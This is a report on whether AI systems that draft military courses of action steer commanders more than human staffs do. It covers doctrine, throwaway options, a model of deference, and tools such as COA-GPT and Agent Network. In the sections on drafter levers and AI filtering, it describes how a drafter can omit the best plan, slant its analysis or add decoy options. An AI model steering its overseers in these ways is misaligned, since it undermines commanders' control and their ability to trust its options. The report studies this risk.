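# Whether AI-drafted options steer commanders more than a human staff's recommendations do

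## How does a set of options steer the person who chooses?

In most modern armed forces, the commander makes the decision and a staff prepares it. The staff are the officers who assess the enemy, work out supply and write the orders. Given a mission, they draw up several possible plans, compare them and brief the commander, usually with a recommendation. Each plan is called a course of action (COA) and describes one way of accomplishing the mission in enough detail to compare it with the others. The option set consists of the COAs that reach the commander, together with the comparison and the recommendation.

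The commander is free to pick any of the options or none, but whoever drafts them determines much of what there is to choose from. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, called the definition of alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". Schattschneider was writing about American party politics, where rivals fight openly over what the issue is. A staff and its commander are on the same side, so this kind of influence can pass without comment. If an AI system takes over the drafting, that influence may grow, shrink or stay the same, and we can't tell which without first knowing how it works when people draft the options.

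### From mission to decision briefing

Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), a planning group typically forms teams to sketch tentative courses of action. The group tests each sketch for viability and takes a selection of the viable ones to the commander, who can rule some out, add others or change them. The staff then develops the remaining plans in detail and, if there is time, wargames each one against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous responses. It then weighs the plans' advantages and disadvantages, rates each plan against the commander's selection criteria, and recommends the one most likely to succeed within the commander's limits on risk and cost. At the decision briefing, the commander can accept a plan with or without changes, merge two or more, or order a new one.

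The US Army's guide for staff planners, *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), follows much the same sequence but gives the staff more say. The staff proposes the criteria for the comparison and the commander approves them. The commander, chief of staff, executive officer or lead planner can set the number and type of courses of action. Officers often set out the results of the comparison in a scoring table called a decision matrix. If they cannot agree on a recommendation, the chief of staff or executive officer picks one, and the staff should tell the commander about any significant disagreement. If the commander rejects every course of action, the staff starts again.

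In practice, commanders are often absent from planning and war games, according to Pitts (2025), who drew in *Planning* on years of observing and coaching battalions in training exercises. He described war games held in the middle of the night, where participants soon fall back on announcing "no change". Vego (2018), in *The Bureaucratization of the U.S. Military Decisionmaking Process*, blamed the process itself. Staffs now prepare a briefing for almost every step, which a fully involved commander would not need, and Vego would rather have commanders write the estimate of the situation themselves, with the staff's input. Pitts argues from experience and Vego from the manuals, and neither measures how common the problem is. But if they are right, many commanders first see their options when they are nearly finished.

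### The five screening tests

A course of action has to pass five tests. In *ATP 5-0.2-1* they take the form of plain questions:

- Suitable: does it solve the problem, and is it legal and ethical?
- Feasible: can the force carry it out with the resources available?
- Acceptable: is it worth the cost or the risk?
- Distinguishable: does it differ significantly from the other solutions?
- Complete: does it cover the critical aspects of the problem from start to finish?

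NATO has nearly the same list, with "exclusivity" in place of distinguishability. Marine Corps University's *COA War Game*, a training module, also requires the plan to meet criteria the commander sets, which may include speed, limits on casualties or political considerations.

These tests catch bad plans. None of them would catch the absence of a good one. Four apply to a single plan on its own, and distinguishability only compares plans that are already in the set. (As Pitts remarks, it applies only if the staff builds more than one.)

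Screening also gives planners a legitimate way to remove a plan. A staff officer has to judge whether an attack is worth its likely casualties, and may judge differently from the commander. Under the NATO procedure, planners must repair or reject a plan that fails a test, and they do not present rejected plans. A commander may therefore never learn that a bolder plan existed and that someone else judged its likely casualties too high.

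### Throwaway options

Under doctrine, staffs should offer several real alternatives, but they do not always do so. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), a retired US Army major who has taught the planning process, wrote of staffs "habituated to producing a directed COA (with two throwaways)". The directed COA, or course of action, is the one the commander already wanted. A throwaway is one that the drafter includes to fill out the set or to make the preferred plan look better, and does not expect the commander to choose.

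Chersicla (2023), in *A Lesson from History*, gave three reasons why planners present only one serious plan among three. They may want to push the commander towards their own favourite. They may think they already know what the commander wants, so alternatives seem a waste of effort. Or they may have run out of time. Only the first is an attempt to steer. If the commander has directed a plan, the commander chose before the briefing, and the other two plans are a formality. But if the staff has guessed at the commander's wishes, the commander may get a plan based on a wrong guess, with no serious alternative.

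The US Center for Army Lessons Learned (2015), in *Military Decisionmaking Process*, listed "one good COA among several throwaway COAs" as a common pitfall. Neither the Center nor Brender tried to establish how common it is. Brender objects on practical grounds that throwaways make poor branch plans and deception plans. A rejected plan that could have worked is still useful as a branch plan if circumstances change, or as a deception plan, which the enemy will find believable because it was a real possibility.

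### The drafter's four levers

The drafter, whether a human staff or an AI system, can affect the commander's choice through what it omits, which alternatives it offers, how it analyzes them and what it recommends. A commander can catch some of these influences more easily than others.

Omission means leaving a workable course of action out of the set, deliberately or not. Pitts watched an airborne battalion whose plan for seizing an airfield consisted of a detailed parachute drop, a route from the drop zones and a circle drawn around the airfield. Staff college graduates had prepared it weeks ahead, and an experienced commander had approved it. At the review afterwards, Pitts gave the commander and staff time to draw the plan they wished they had used. In 15 minutes they had one that Pitts judged much better. They had the benefit of hindsight, but the case shows how a competent commander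 can approve a weak plan when nobody has offered a stronger one.

Economists have studied deliberate steering. Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, modelled a principal (the person in charge) who lets an agent with different preferences choose a project. The principal can verify the characteristics of the chosen project but does not know which others were available. Commanders are in much the same position, because they can ask about the fuel or timing of a plan they are shown but not of one they have never heard of.

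*Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (Guo and Shmaya, 2022) models a setting closer to the military format, in which an agent sees every available project and proposes some of them, and the principal picks one or none. Without constraints, the agent tends to propose a favourite and hide the rest, even projects that would be "superstars" for the principal. The power to refuse protects the principal, who would otherwise receive only the agent's favourite.

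Guo and Shmaya worked out the rule that minimizes the principal's worst possible loss, meaning the gap between the best available project and what the principal can expect to get. When the agent may propose only one project, the principal approves it outright if it is good enough for the principal. Otherwise, the principal approves it with a probability that drops as the agent's own gain rises, so the agent no longer gains by hiding a better project. The worst possible loss is smaller still when the agent may propose several projects, because the principal can fall back on another project instead of refusing. Two projects are enough for this, the one the agent wants to propose and the one the principal would like best. By that reasoning, a briefing with three plans is no safer than a briefing with two, unless the extra plan is the one the commander would have wanted.

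The result applies only partly to a headquarters. A commander cannot reasonably refuse plans at random, and has to guess what the drafter stands to gain. Refusing also takes up planning time. When an attack is due at dawn, a commander can hardly tell the staff to start over, which weakens the main check on omission.

The choice of alternatives can also steer a commander. A briefing has room for only a few plans, so leaving some out is unavoidable and looks normal. An inferior plan takes a place that a serious rival could have had, and it may also make the plan beside it look better than it would alone.

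Analysis covers the estimates and weights that the drafter attaches to each plan. In the method that Brender recommends, the staff compares plans by how far they reduce the two to four highest risks, and the weighting of those risks is "completely at the planner's discretion". Changing the weights can reverse the ranking without any false figures. The Center for Army Lessons Learned asked officers in a war game not to defend a plan because they had developed it, and not to let their sense of the commander's wishes influence them. The commander can at least see the analysis and challenge it, though often only with knowledge from the same staff.

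A recommendation is the most open way to steer a commander, because the commander knows that it is advice and who is giving it. It works because the staff has spent longer on the problem and because agreeing is quicker than starting an argument.

### The deference margin

The effect of a recommendation by itself depends on how readily the commander goes along with it. This report calls that the deference margin, meaning how much better another visible option must look before the commander rejects the recommended one. The term does not come from doctrine, and real commanders don't have such a number in mind, but it helps separate the effect of the recommendation from the other ways a set of options can steer the choice.

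In an invented example, a commander would value six workable plans at 80, 74, 70, 60, 50 and 45 after studying them all properly. The drafter wants the plan valued at 70 and recommends it. The deference margin is 5, and the briefing has room for three plans.

| What the drafter does | Values the commander sees | Best rival's lead over the 70 | Plan the commander picks | Commander's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
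| Shows the top three honestly | 80, 74, 70 | 10 | the 80 | 0 |
| Omits the 80 | 74, 70, 60 | 4 | the 70 | 10 |
| Shows the top three, but marks the 80 down by 6 | 74, 74, 70 | 4 | the 70 | 10 |

The drafter cannot steer the commander with an honest briefing. The commander would reject even a recommendation for the 74-point plan, because the 80-point plan beats it by 6. In general, when the best plan is in the set and the analysis is honest, a commander who follows the recommendation loses at most the margin. That limit no longer holds if the drafter omits the best plan or falsifies the analysis. In both of the lower rows, the commander gives up 10 points but believes the loss is 4.

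In symbols, let *b* be the value of the best workable plan, *s* the value of the best plan in the set, *m* the margin, and *e* the amount by which the analysis shrinks that plan's lead over the recommended one. If the commander accepts the recommendation, the loss is at most (*b* − *s*) + *e* + *m*. Marking the 70 up by 6 would shrink the lead just as much as marking the 80 down by 6, and *e* covers both. The commander sets only *m*, while the drafter controls the other two terms.

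Scepticism about recommendations is therefore a limited defence. Suppose the drafter shows only the 60, the 50 and the 45, and recommends the 60. Even a commander who gave the recommendation no weight would choose the 60, and lose 20 points compared with the omitted 80. Independent knowledge does protect the commander, so omission works best on plans the commander would not have thought of. NATO commanders decide on their own estimate, experience and judgement as well as the staff's advice, and one who has already thought of the 80 will ask why it is missing.

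Steering power is how far the drafter can move the choice away from what the commander would pick after seeing every workable plan. An AI drafter inherits a human staff's steering power if it can move the same commander, on the same problem, about as far as the staff could. It amplifies that power if it can move the choice further and reduces it if it can't move it as far. The baseline is an ordinary staff, including its use of throwaway options, rather than a hypothetical neutral briefing. Steering power doesn't measure the quality of the plans, so an AI system might find a plan worth 85 that no officer would have thought of and still have more control over the choice than the officers had. Using an AI drafter may also weaken one source of steering power while strengthening another. A commander might defer less to a machine's recommendation, which lowers *m*, but be less able to notice what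 the machine left out.

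## How strongly do human staffs steer their commanders?

Nobody seems to have directly measured how strongly a human staff steers its commander. A researcher would need to know which workable plans the staff left out and what the commander would have chosen after seeing them, and both are hard to establish in a working headquarters. The evidence comes from officials' accounts of how they present options, from a few decisions that surprised the people who drafted the options, and from experiments, most of them on shoppers and other civilians. Much of it concerns presidents rather than commanders in the field, because presidents' advisers write memoirs and talk to reporters.

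### The plan in the middle

A well-known way for an adviser to sell a plan is to present it as the sane choice between two extremes. Some people in Washington call this the "Option C" gimmick, according to The National Interest's *"Option C" and Other Gimmicks* (2013). In their book on American decisions in Vietnam, Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts described policy papers that set the favoured option between "two patently unacceptable extremes of humiliating defeat and total war". The options of 1964 are a familiar example. The middle option was usually a gradual increase in troops or commitment. Each increase looked like the only reasonable choice at the time, but together they led to a large war that nobody had chosen as a whole.

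A set of options can take this shape without anyone intending to steer. For *Mending the Broken Dialogue*, Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes (2016) interviewed former officials about how the US military prepares options for presidents. They found that planners short of time often work out only one course of action in full and add "high" and "low" variants in less detail. An outsider can't tell from the briefing whether the staff was manipulating the president or had run out of time, and in both cases the president has only one plan worth choosing.

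Some leaders respond by splitting the difference, which gives planners a reason to inflate their requests. *Obama vs. the Generals* (Brooks, 2013) quoted a former White House official as saying that planners who believe a mission needs 50,000 troops, and who expect the White House to halve every figure, will ask for 100,000.

If the leader always cuts requests by a share *c*, planners who need *N* troops have to exaggerate and ask for *N* / (1 − *c*). Suppose the leader notices the padding and starts cutting by 60% instead of half. Planners who need 50,000 troops then ask for 125,000, while a staff that asked honestly for 50,000 would get 20,000. After a few rounds of this, the leader can no longer tell from a request how many troops the mission needs.

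The official's figures were hypothetical, and according to The National Interest, it was difficult to judge from outside whether Brooks was right about the relationship. Large requests that civilians suspect are a trick may also reflect ordinary professional caution. Davidson and colleagues explain that officers learn it is safer to overstate a threat than to understate it, and that a larger force usually means less danger for each soldier. Whatever the motive, the effect on the decision can be large. Estimates from 1992 that intervening in Bosnia would take 400,000 troops later "paralyzed" the Clinton administration.

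### Options that leaders were not expected to choose

Throwaway options carry a risk for the drafter, because the person in charge may pick one.

The oldest example comes from Athens in 415 BC. Thucydides writes in *The Peloponnesian War* that the assembly voted to send sixty ships to Sicily under three generals, one of whom, Nicias, had not wanted the command. Five days later, when the assembly met to discuss equipping the fleet, Nicias argued for calling off the expedition but failed to persuade the crowd. He then spoke again, hoping to change their minds "by the extravagance of his estimates". He told them they would need a large army with archers and slingers, overwhelming superiority at sea and a great quantity of supplies. The Athenians became even keener, because they thought Nicias had given good advice and that an expedition on this scale would be perfectly safe.

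Chersicla treats the speech as a throwaway option that went wrong, but the comparison only partly fits. According to Thucydides, Nicias also wanted to sail as safely as possible if he had to sail at all, and the larger force served that aim. He also raised the stated requirements of a plan the Athenians had already approved rather than adding a new one, which is closer to slanted analysis. Thucydides was in exile from Athens at the time and did not hear the speech, so his account of Nicias's motives is second-hand at best.

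The killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani is a better-documented case, although the witnesses disagree. Soleimani led the Quds Force, the arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard that operates abroad. On 27 December 2019, a rocket attack on a base in Iraq killed an American contractor. Officials gave President Trump a list of possible responses that included killing Soleimani. Trump approved air strikes on an Iranian-backed militia instead. Days later, US drones killed Soleimani in Baghdad on Trump's orders.

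New York Times reporters gave the best-known explanation, in an article republished as Firstpost's *Qassem Soleimani death amid escalating tensions over US embassy attack* (2020). They wrote that the Pentagon had "tacked on" the Soleimani option, "mainly to make other options seem reasonable", and that top officials were stunned when Trump took it. They added that Pentagon officials had often offered presidents improbable options to make others more palatable. In The Day's *National security advisers didn't expect Trump to order attack on Soleimani* (2020), an unnamed senior official similarly said that the option was one of several follow-up steps on a briefing slide and that Trump's choice was unexpected. But a spokeswoman for General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said some of the characterizations from other sources were false, without specifying which.

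General Kenneth McKenzie, who ran US Central Command at the time, wrote in *Inside the decision to assassinate Iran's ruthless general* (reprinted by Middle East Transparent, 2024) that he asked about a plan to strike Soleimani soon after taking command in March 2019, and that his people then spent months developing one. On 28 December he sent up a list of targets in Iraq and Syria that included Soleimani, although he preferred to hit a group of logistics sites. That evening he finished a paper on the risks of killing Soleimani, in which he did not recommend against it. Interviewed for Schifrin and Sagalyn's *Former CENTCOM head's new book reflects on leading most active command* (2024), he went further and called the strike his recommendation.

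Other reports suggest that the option was serious. According to MSNBC, officials told NBC that Mark Esper, the defence secretary, had set out the pros and cons for Trump and made clear that he favoured killing Soleimani. According to Esper's memoir, as summarized in Iran Times' *Trump wanted to attack Iran in abstract but backed away* (2022), the whole national security team supported the decision. Months earlier, Trump had said he would approve the killing only if Iran "hit Americans", according to an NBC report cited by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. If officials had left the killing off the list after an American died, he might well have asked why.

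It is well established that the option was on the list and that the commander responsible at first preferred a different target. The claim that someone included it for show rests on anonymous sources. Three former officials, Alice Friend, Mara Karlin and Loren DeJonge Schulman, wrote more cautiously in The Washington Post's *Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani* (2020) that policymakers were "perhaps hoping" to push Trump towards a middle course. McKenzie and Esper gave their accounts on the record, but years later, and few officials would want to admit offering a president an assassination they didn't expect him to order. People at different levels may also have forwarded the option for different reasons.

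McKenzie's account contains a clearer example that has had less attention and doesn't require us to guess at anyone's motives. He forwarded several other options without recommending them, including a strike on a Quds Force commander in Yemen and an attack on the *Saviz*, an Iranian intelligence ship in the Red Sea. Trump approved both. The strike in Yemen missed the commander, and McKenzie put off the attack on the ship.

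Friend, Karlin and Schulman concluded that officials should weed out bad options before they reach the president. That would prevent accidents of this kind, but it would also give those officials more control over the choice, because they would decide which options to leave out.

### Experiments on defaults and middle options

A recommendation resembles a default, an option that takes effect unless the chooser picks another. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared an opt-out design, in which the option was preselected, with an opt-in design, in which people had to select it themselves. On average, preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, uptake rose by about 27 percentage points.

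The effect of defaults varied greatly from one setting to another. It was significant and positive in 46 datasets, not significant in ten and negative in two, and random sampling error explained only 2% of the variation. Defaults worked best for consumer purchases and less well for environmental choices, perhaps because people hold firmer views about the environment.

White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, pointed to policy studies in which defaults failed, including a donation default that did not increase donations.

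Like a default, a recommended course of action carries an endorsement, the impression that someone who knows the subject thinks it is the right choice. It is not strictly a default, because nothing happens until the commander approves it. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two raters score how strongly each default came across as an endorsement, on a scale from 0 to 2. Each extra point was associated with an effect about 0.32 standard deviations larger. Defaults that looked like the status quo also had larger effects. The team cites an experiment in which defaults had less effect when people distrusted whoever had set them.

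In a headquarters, this would mean that the deference margin grows with the commander's trust in the staff, and perhaps also once preparations for the recommended plan have begun. The experiments don't show how large the margin is, because they measured how many people changed their choice, not how much worse an option those people would accept. A 27-point shift could come entirely from people who had almost no preference between the options.

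"Option C" relies instead on what psychologists call the compromise effect, in which people are more likely to choose an option when it sits between two others. Kubalová (2021), in *Impact of Introducing the Middle Alternative*, pooled 69 comparisons from eight studies of consumer products, with more than 14,000 choices in total. Each comparison measured how often people chose a product from a pair and how often they chose it when a third product was added that put it in the middle. The odds of choosing it were 1.53 times as high in the middle position. At that rate, if half of people chose a product from a pair, about 60% would choose it as the middle of three. Kubalová considers the effect very small, and it varied widely between comparisons.

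The effect could be larger in a military briefing. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016), which covers 142 experimental observations, found a weaker effect in studies that compared pairs with sets of three, as all of Kubalová's did, and in those where people traded price against quality. The effect was stronger when the options differed in more respects and when some of their features were not numerical. Courses of action differ in speed, casualties, surprise and political risk, and a staff can't reliably quantify all of these. However, the participants in these experiments had no staff to question and were not responsible for soldiers' lives.

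*The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect* (Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt, 2011), an earlier analysis of 83 comparisons, found no significant difference between undergraduates and other groups, which makes it a little less likely that the effect is peculiar to students. The strength of the effect also didn't depend on how far the extreme options were from the middle one. If the same is true of war plans, a drafter gains nothing by making the alternatives absurd, and moderate ones would attract less suspicion.

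A drafter may keep its influence even when it offers more options. *Seemingly More Extreme* reports that, in nine studies with 9,671 participants, people chose objectively more extreme options when they had more to choose from. Larger sets tend to contain several options near each end, which makes each of those options seem less extreme. A staff that wants its commander to choose an aggressive plan might therefore do better to add two even more aggressive plans than to add a cautious one.

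The nearest thing to a military test is *Elicitation of Cognitive Biases in Military Decision-Making Contexts*, by Livingston, Decker and colleagues, from the US Naval Research Laboratory. They gave participants short decision problems that included a middle option. In about a third of cases, participants said they had looked for a balance or picked the middle option. Many choices, though not a majority, fitted the biases under study. Adding graphs made no difference. They do not describe the participants as officers, and their sample question on the compromise effect is about which buses a transport company should rent.

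No study appears to measure how often commanders accept the plan their staff recommends. The rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because staffs might recommend what they think their commanders want, and a high rate could then mean that commanders steer their staffs.

### What limits a staff's influence

Presidents seldom accept a plan as proposed. A former senior planner on the Joint Staff described to Davidson and colleagues the outcome that the doctrine seems to expect, in which the president thanks the commander and agrees to the plan. They found that this almost never happens, because civilians treat a proposed plan as the start of a conversation. Payne (2023), in *Bargaining with the Military*, similarly argues that research on deference to the military covers only some of the strategies open to a president. Field commanders may behave differently because they have spent their careers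 in the same profession as their staffs. This makes them better at spotting a weak plan but may also lead them to share the staff's assumptions.

Commanders can guard against being steered by giving guidance before the staff has settled on a plan. A commander who says early on which risks are acceptable, or names an approach the staff must examine, makes it harder for the staff to leave that approach out. But good guidance depends on knowing what is possible. Davidson and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg dilemma, because the military wants a clear objective before it plans in detail, while the president wants to know the costs and risks before settling on an objective. Commanders with long experience of similar operations depend less on the staff for this knowledge.

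Commanders can also ask for other plans, if they have time. Presidents and their aides may wait weeks for a single workable course of action. During the Syrian civil war, the Pentagon continued crisis planning for two years while the White House asked for more options, and many of the plans went out of date as Syria fell apart. The most useful product was a short public letter that General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent to the Senate about 25 months in. Dempsey set out five options with different objectives, gave the costs and risks of each, and wrote that the decision to use force belonged to civilian leaders.

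If a staff won't provide options, a leader can sometimes turn to another drafter. In the late 1990s the Clinton administration wanted ways to act against al-Qaeda, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs "simply did not want to provide options", according to James Steinberg, then deputy national security adviser. The administration gave most of the work to the CIA. Leaders don't always have such an alternative, and the military can affect a decision without drafting anything, as it did when George W. Bush was considering intervention in Darfur. Military advisers refused to discuss options without a formal request. Civilian officials assumed a request would leak to the press, so they never made one.

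Leaders also learn their advisers' habits. When the former CIA officer Bruce Riedel presented an "Option C" set on Afghanistan in 2009, the senior officials in the room all saw it as a stunt, according to Bob Woodward's account, quoted in The National Interest. People who recognize the trick can discount the middle option or ask for options between it and the extremes.

Advisers learn their leaders' habits too. After an attack on a Saudi oil complex in September 2019, Trump wanted the harshest response available, and Esper opposed it. Esper and Milley knew that Trump always wanted fewer troops in the Middle East, so they emphasized how many more he would have to send, and he backed off. Iran Times gives this account from Esper's memoir, and Esper may have exaggerated his influence. If he is right, the two men changed Trump's mind by choosing the facts most likely to move him, without hiding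 an option or, as far as the account shows, giving a false figure.

Even a staff that wants to steer its commander, and has every opportunity to do so, often misjudges what the commander will do. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, the Pentagon offered Trump several ways to retaliate. He approved the one likely to do the most damage, which Esper had not wanted. Hours later, on hearing that it might kill up to 150 Iranians, Trump cancelled the attack instead of choosing a milder option. People who design choices for others are often poor at predicting the results, as Jachimowicz and colleagues note of those who set defaults.

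## What do AI systems now draft for commanders?

AI systems now write courses of action, strike options and orders for American headquarters, and some also run war games to compare the plans. Most of the public evidence comes from US experiments and exercises, which measured how fast the systems work and how many of their plans were feasible. Much less information is available about how the systems choose the few plans a commander sees.

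### One option set, from tasking to approval

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), a paper from the US Army Research Laboratory, describes an early AI planning assistant in unusual detail. The assistant runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model (an AI system that learns from a vast amount of text and produces text in reply to a request). Models have improved greatly since then, but the design still shows where a drafter can influence a commander.

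The developers write the first instructions before there is a mission to plan for. Goecks and Waytowich gave the model a standing prompt that cast it as a commander's assistant, set the format for a plan and added a few lines of doctrine on manoeuvre, attack and defence. At the same stage, they limited each unit to one of two commands: move to a point and fight anything on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit. Each unit followed its command until the battle ended or someone issued a new plan. The model therefore couldn't propose a plan that held back a reserve until the enemy had committed its forces.

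The commander or staff supplies the mission, the terrain and a list of units with their types and positions. The test scenario ran in a modified version of the video game *StarCraft II*. A task force had to cross a river by four bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. The list included every enemy unit, information a real headquarters would rarely have.

The model writes a name, an overview and a set of unit commands for each plan, and the software draws the plan on a map. The prompt also requires the overview to explain why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable. These are four of the five screening tests that human staffs apply. The fifth, "complete", becomes a rule that every friendly unit must have a command. In this design, the model writes the justification for its own plans, and nobody checks them before the commander does.

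With COA-GPT, the commander decides how many plans to ask for, picks a favourite and can request changes in ordinary language. The prompt doesn't ask the model to rank the plans or recommend one. But the software simulates the battle only after the commander has approved a final plan, whereas under doctrine, staffs wargame the plans before comparing them. A commander who used COA-GPT this way would choose between plans based on the model's own descriptions. A later version could easily run the simulation before the commander chooses.

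Each request in the COA-GPT experiments asked for a single plan, so the experiments didn't test how people choose. Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans for each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times. The versions with human feedback received the same two written corrections every time. The text-only version without feedback scored higher on average than earlier AI methods. After feedback, the best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's average score.

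COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this may be because its units received one command at the start, while the expert and the other AI methods could issue new ones throughout. The scoring gave a plan 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and deducted 10 for each friendly unit lost, so an even exchange left the score unchanged. A commander who cared more about casualties might rank the same plans differently.

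According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the Army took a newer version of the tool to a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. Leaders at several levels can now direct the AI by drawing on a shared map. Researchers can also swap components without rebuilding the system. This is convenient for laboratory work, but in a headquarters a new model could change which plans appear without changing how the screen looks.

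### Speed and viability in the Air Force trials

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of short trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Teams of software developers built planning tools in about two weeks, and the Air Force compared crews who used them with crews who didn't. The crews' problems were much smaller than planning a brigade's battle. In DASH 2, for example, crews had to find the best available weapon to destroy a target that someone had already identified.

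Two vendors in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That is about 300 solutions per problem, far more than a commander could read, so a person or a program has to narrow them to a handful. The department's account doesn't explain how. Whoever sets that filter has considerable control over the commander's choice, and could also use the large pool to find plausible but weaker options that make a favoured one look better.

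The department reported that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised that above 90%. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was more guarded in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said that AI tools produced ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, but that not all of the AI's plans were viable. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Both accounts can be true if the human plans failed about as often.

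In the DASH 3 trial, AI tools and American, Canadian and British operators drafted plans for tasks such as long-range strikes and moving aircraft to new bases. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force article by Henley, reported that the best tool took less than a minute and that 97% of its plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

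Richards and Arrington (2026) note in *The Machine Staff* that the 97% came from a single vendor, which had standardized the data, cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the narrative material before the software started on the problem. They also note that the trial was a two-week sprint, far from full deployment. In a working headquarters, somebody has to prepare the data while the situation is changing, and no plan will include an aircraft that is missing from the spreadsheet.

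The comparison also favors the AI tools by setting the best of several against typical human performance. Weather is another weak point. The DASH 3 simulation couldn't fully include it, so organizers announced airfield closures and delays by hand. Claude's example of a subtle error in DASH 2 also involved weather. One operator, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point.

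A viability score, like the screening tests that staffs use, can't show whether the best plan is missing. Generating hundreds of workable candidates probably makes it more likely that the best plan is among them, which is an advantage over a tired staff with time for only three. But the commander benefits only if that plan survives the filtering.

### Thunderforge, Agent Network and Maven

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's outreach arm to Silicon Valley, chose Scale AI to lead a planning project called Thunderforge, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025). The US headquarters for the Indo-Pacific and for Europe were to use it first. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Thunderforge was designed to draft operations plans and orders, wargame courses of action automatically, and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks.

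Scale AI announced that Anduril, a defence company, was connecting Scale's language models to its own simulation software, so one system would both write plans and assess them. Because the simulation software is separate, it could expose errors that the language models missed. But if both rely on the same mistaken assumption about how the enemy will respond, the simulation will make a bad plan look good.

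Indo-Pacific Command planned to try Thunderforge in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. An official described the plan to Defense One, and the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance republished the remarks in *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*.

The best-known figure for Thunderforge, a 36% cut in planning time, comes from Scale AI, the company that builds it, in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a promotional page for an e-book. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) makes the narrower claim that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with results at least as good. It credits the test to "a leading defense research organization" without naming it, and no test report appears to be public. In mission analysis, a staff works out what its orders require, before anyone develops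 a course of action. So even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence of how well the system drafts options.

Early analysis can still shape the options that come later. In an experiment described by Small Wars Journal (2026), 14 students did mission analysis by hand, while two others built AI agents (programs that carry out a series of tasks on a user's behalf) to do it. Those two had to decide what the software should look for, a job the other team split among 14 people.

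Agent Network, launched in June 2026, is closer to live operations. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Contractors include Palantir and Lumbra, and three regional commands are partners. The department stresses that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders make every decision.

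COA-GPT drafts plans when a commander asks for them, while Agent Network can start the process when its software finds something. Its agents therefore influence which matters reach the commander, much as a duty officer does when deciding whether to wake the general. The launch announcement omits how many options commanders see and how the agents rank them.

Defence offices outside Agent Network are also building agents. An intelligence security official told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*). The Pentagon office that leads Agent Network became the "Super Intelligence Office" in November, but its existing programmes continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

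The US military has also used a language model in war. Kane and Chaudhry write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude in Operation Epic Fury through Palantir's Maven Smart System.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an invented example of how such a system might produce options. Analysts ask for a list of targets, and the software ranks them, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only forces already on station. The commander then weighs a revised plan with a larger blast radius against the risk that the target will escape. By then the analyst has narrowed the choice twice, by picking the target and by limiting the forces, so the model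 may not be the cause if the final options are poor.

Staff officers can also draft with general-purpose chatbots. Richards and Arrington note that in August 2026 the department added a version of ChatGPT to its internal AI platform for work that includes planning and logistics documents. A commander may not always know how much of a human staff's plan came from a model. Richards and Arrington favor smaller staffs with more expertise per officer, which would also leave fewer people to challenge a draft.

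### A brigade that kept plan development with people

AI can speed up planning without writing the courses of action. In an article for the Modern War Institute, three captains described how their brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI at a training centre at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The staff took about 23 hours to produce each of three complete brigade orders, which the captains consider much faster than most brigades manage.

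The AI extracted tasks, constraints and deadlines from the division's order and wrote a first draft of the mission analysis. Later, the lead planner talked through the finished concept for 20 minutes while a tool transcribed him, and the staff had a correctly formatted draft order half an hour later. The executive officer also had the AI generate awkward questions for staff meetings, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early.

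The planner developed the courses of action by hand, at the map, with the commander and the operations officer. The captains call this the most important finding of the exercise. They argue that developing a plan means judging what is decisive and how much risk to accept, which is the commander's job.

The captains are cautious about AI drafts partly because of the errors they saw. The tools produced wrong unit names, reversed phase lines (the lines on a map that mark stages of an advance), invented control measures and misjudged travel times by 30 to 60 minutes. Section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to assume that the output was correct. The case had no comparison group, and the captains were assessing their own staff's work, so it shows that a brigade can work this way but not that doing so produces better plans.

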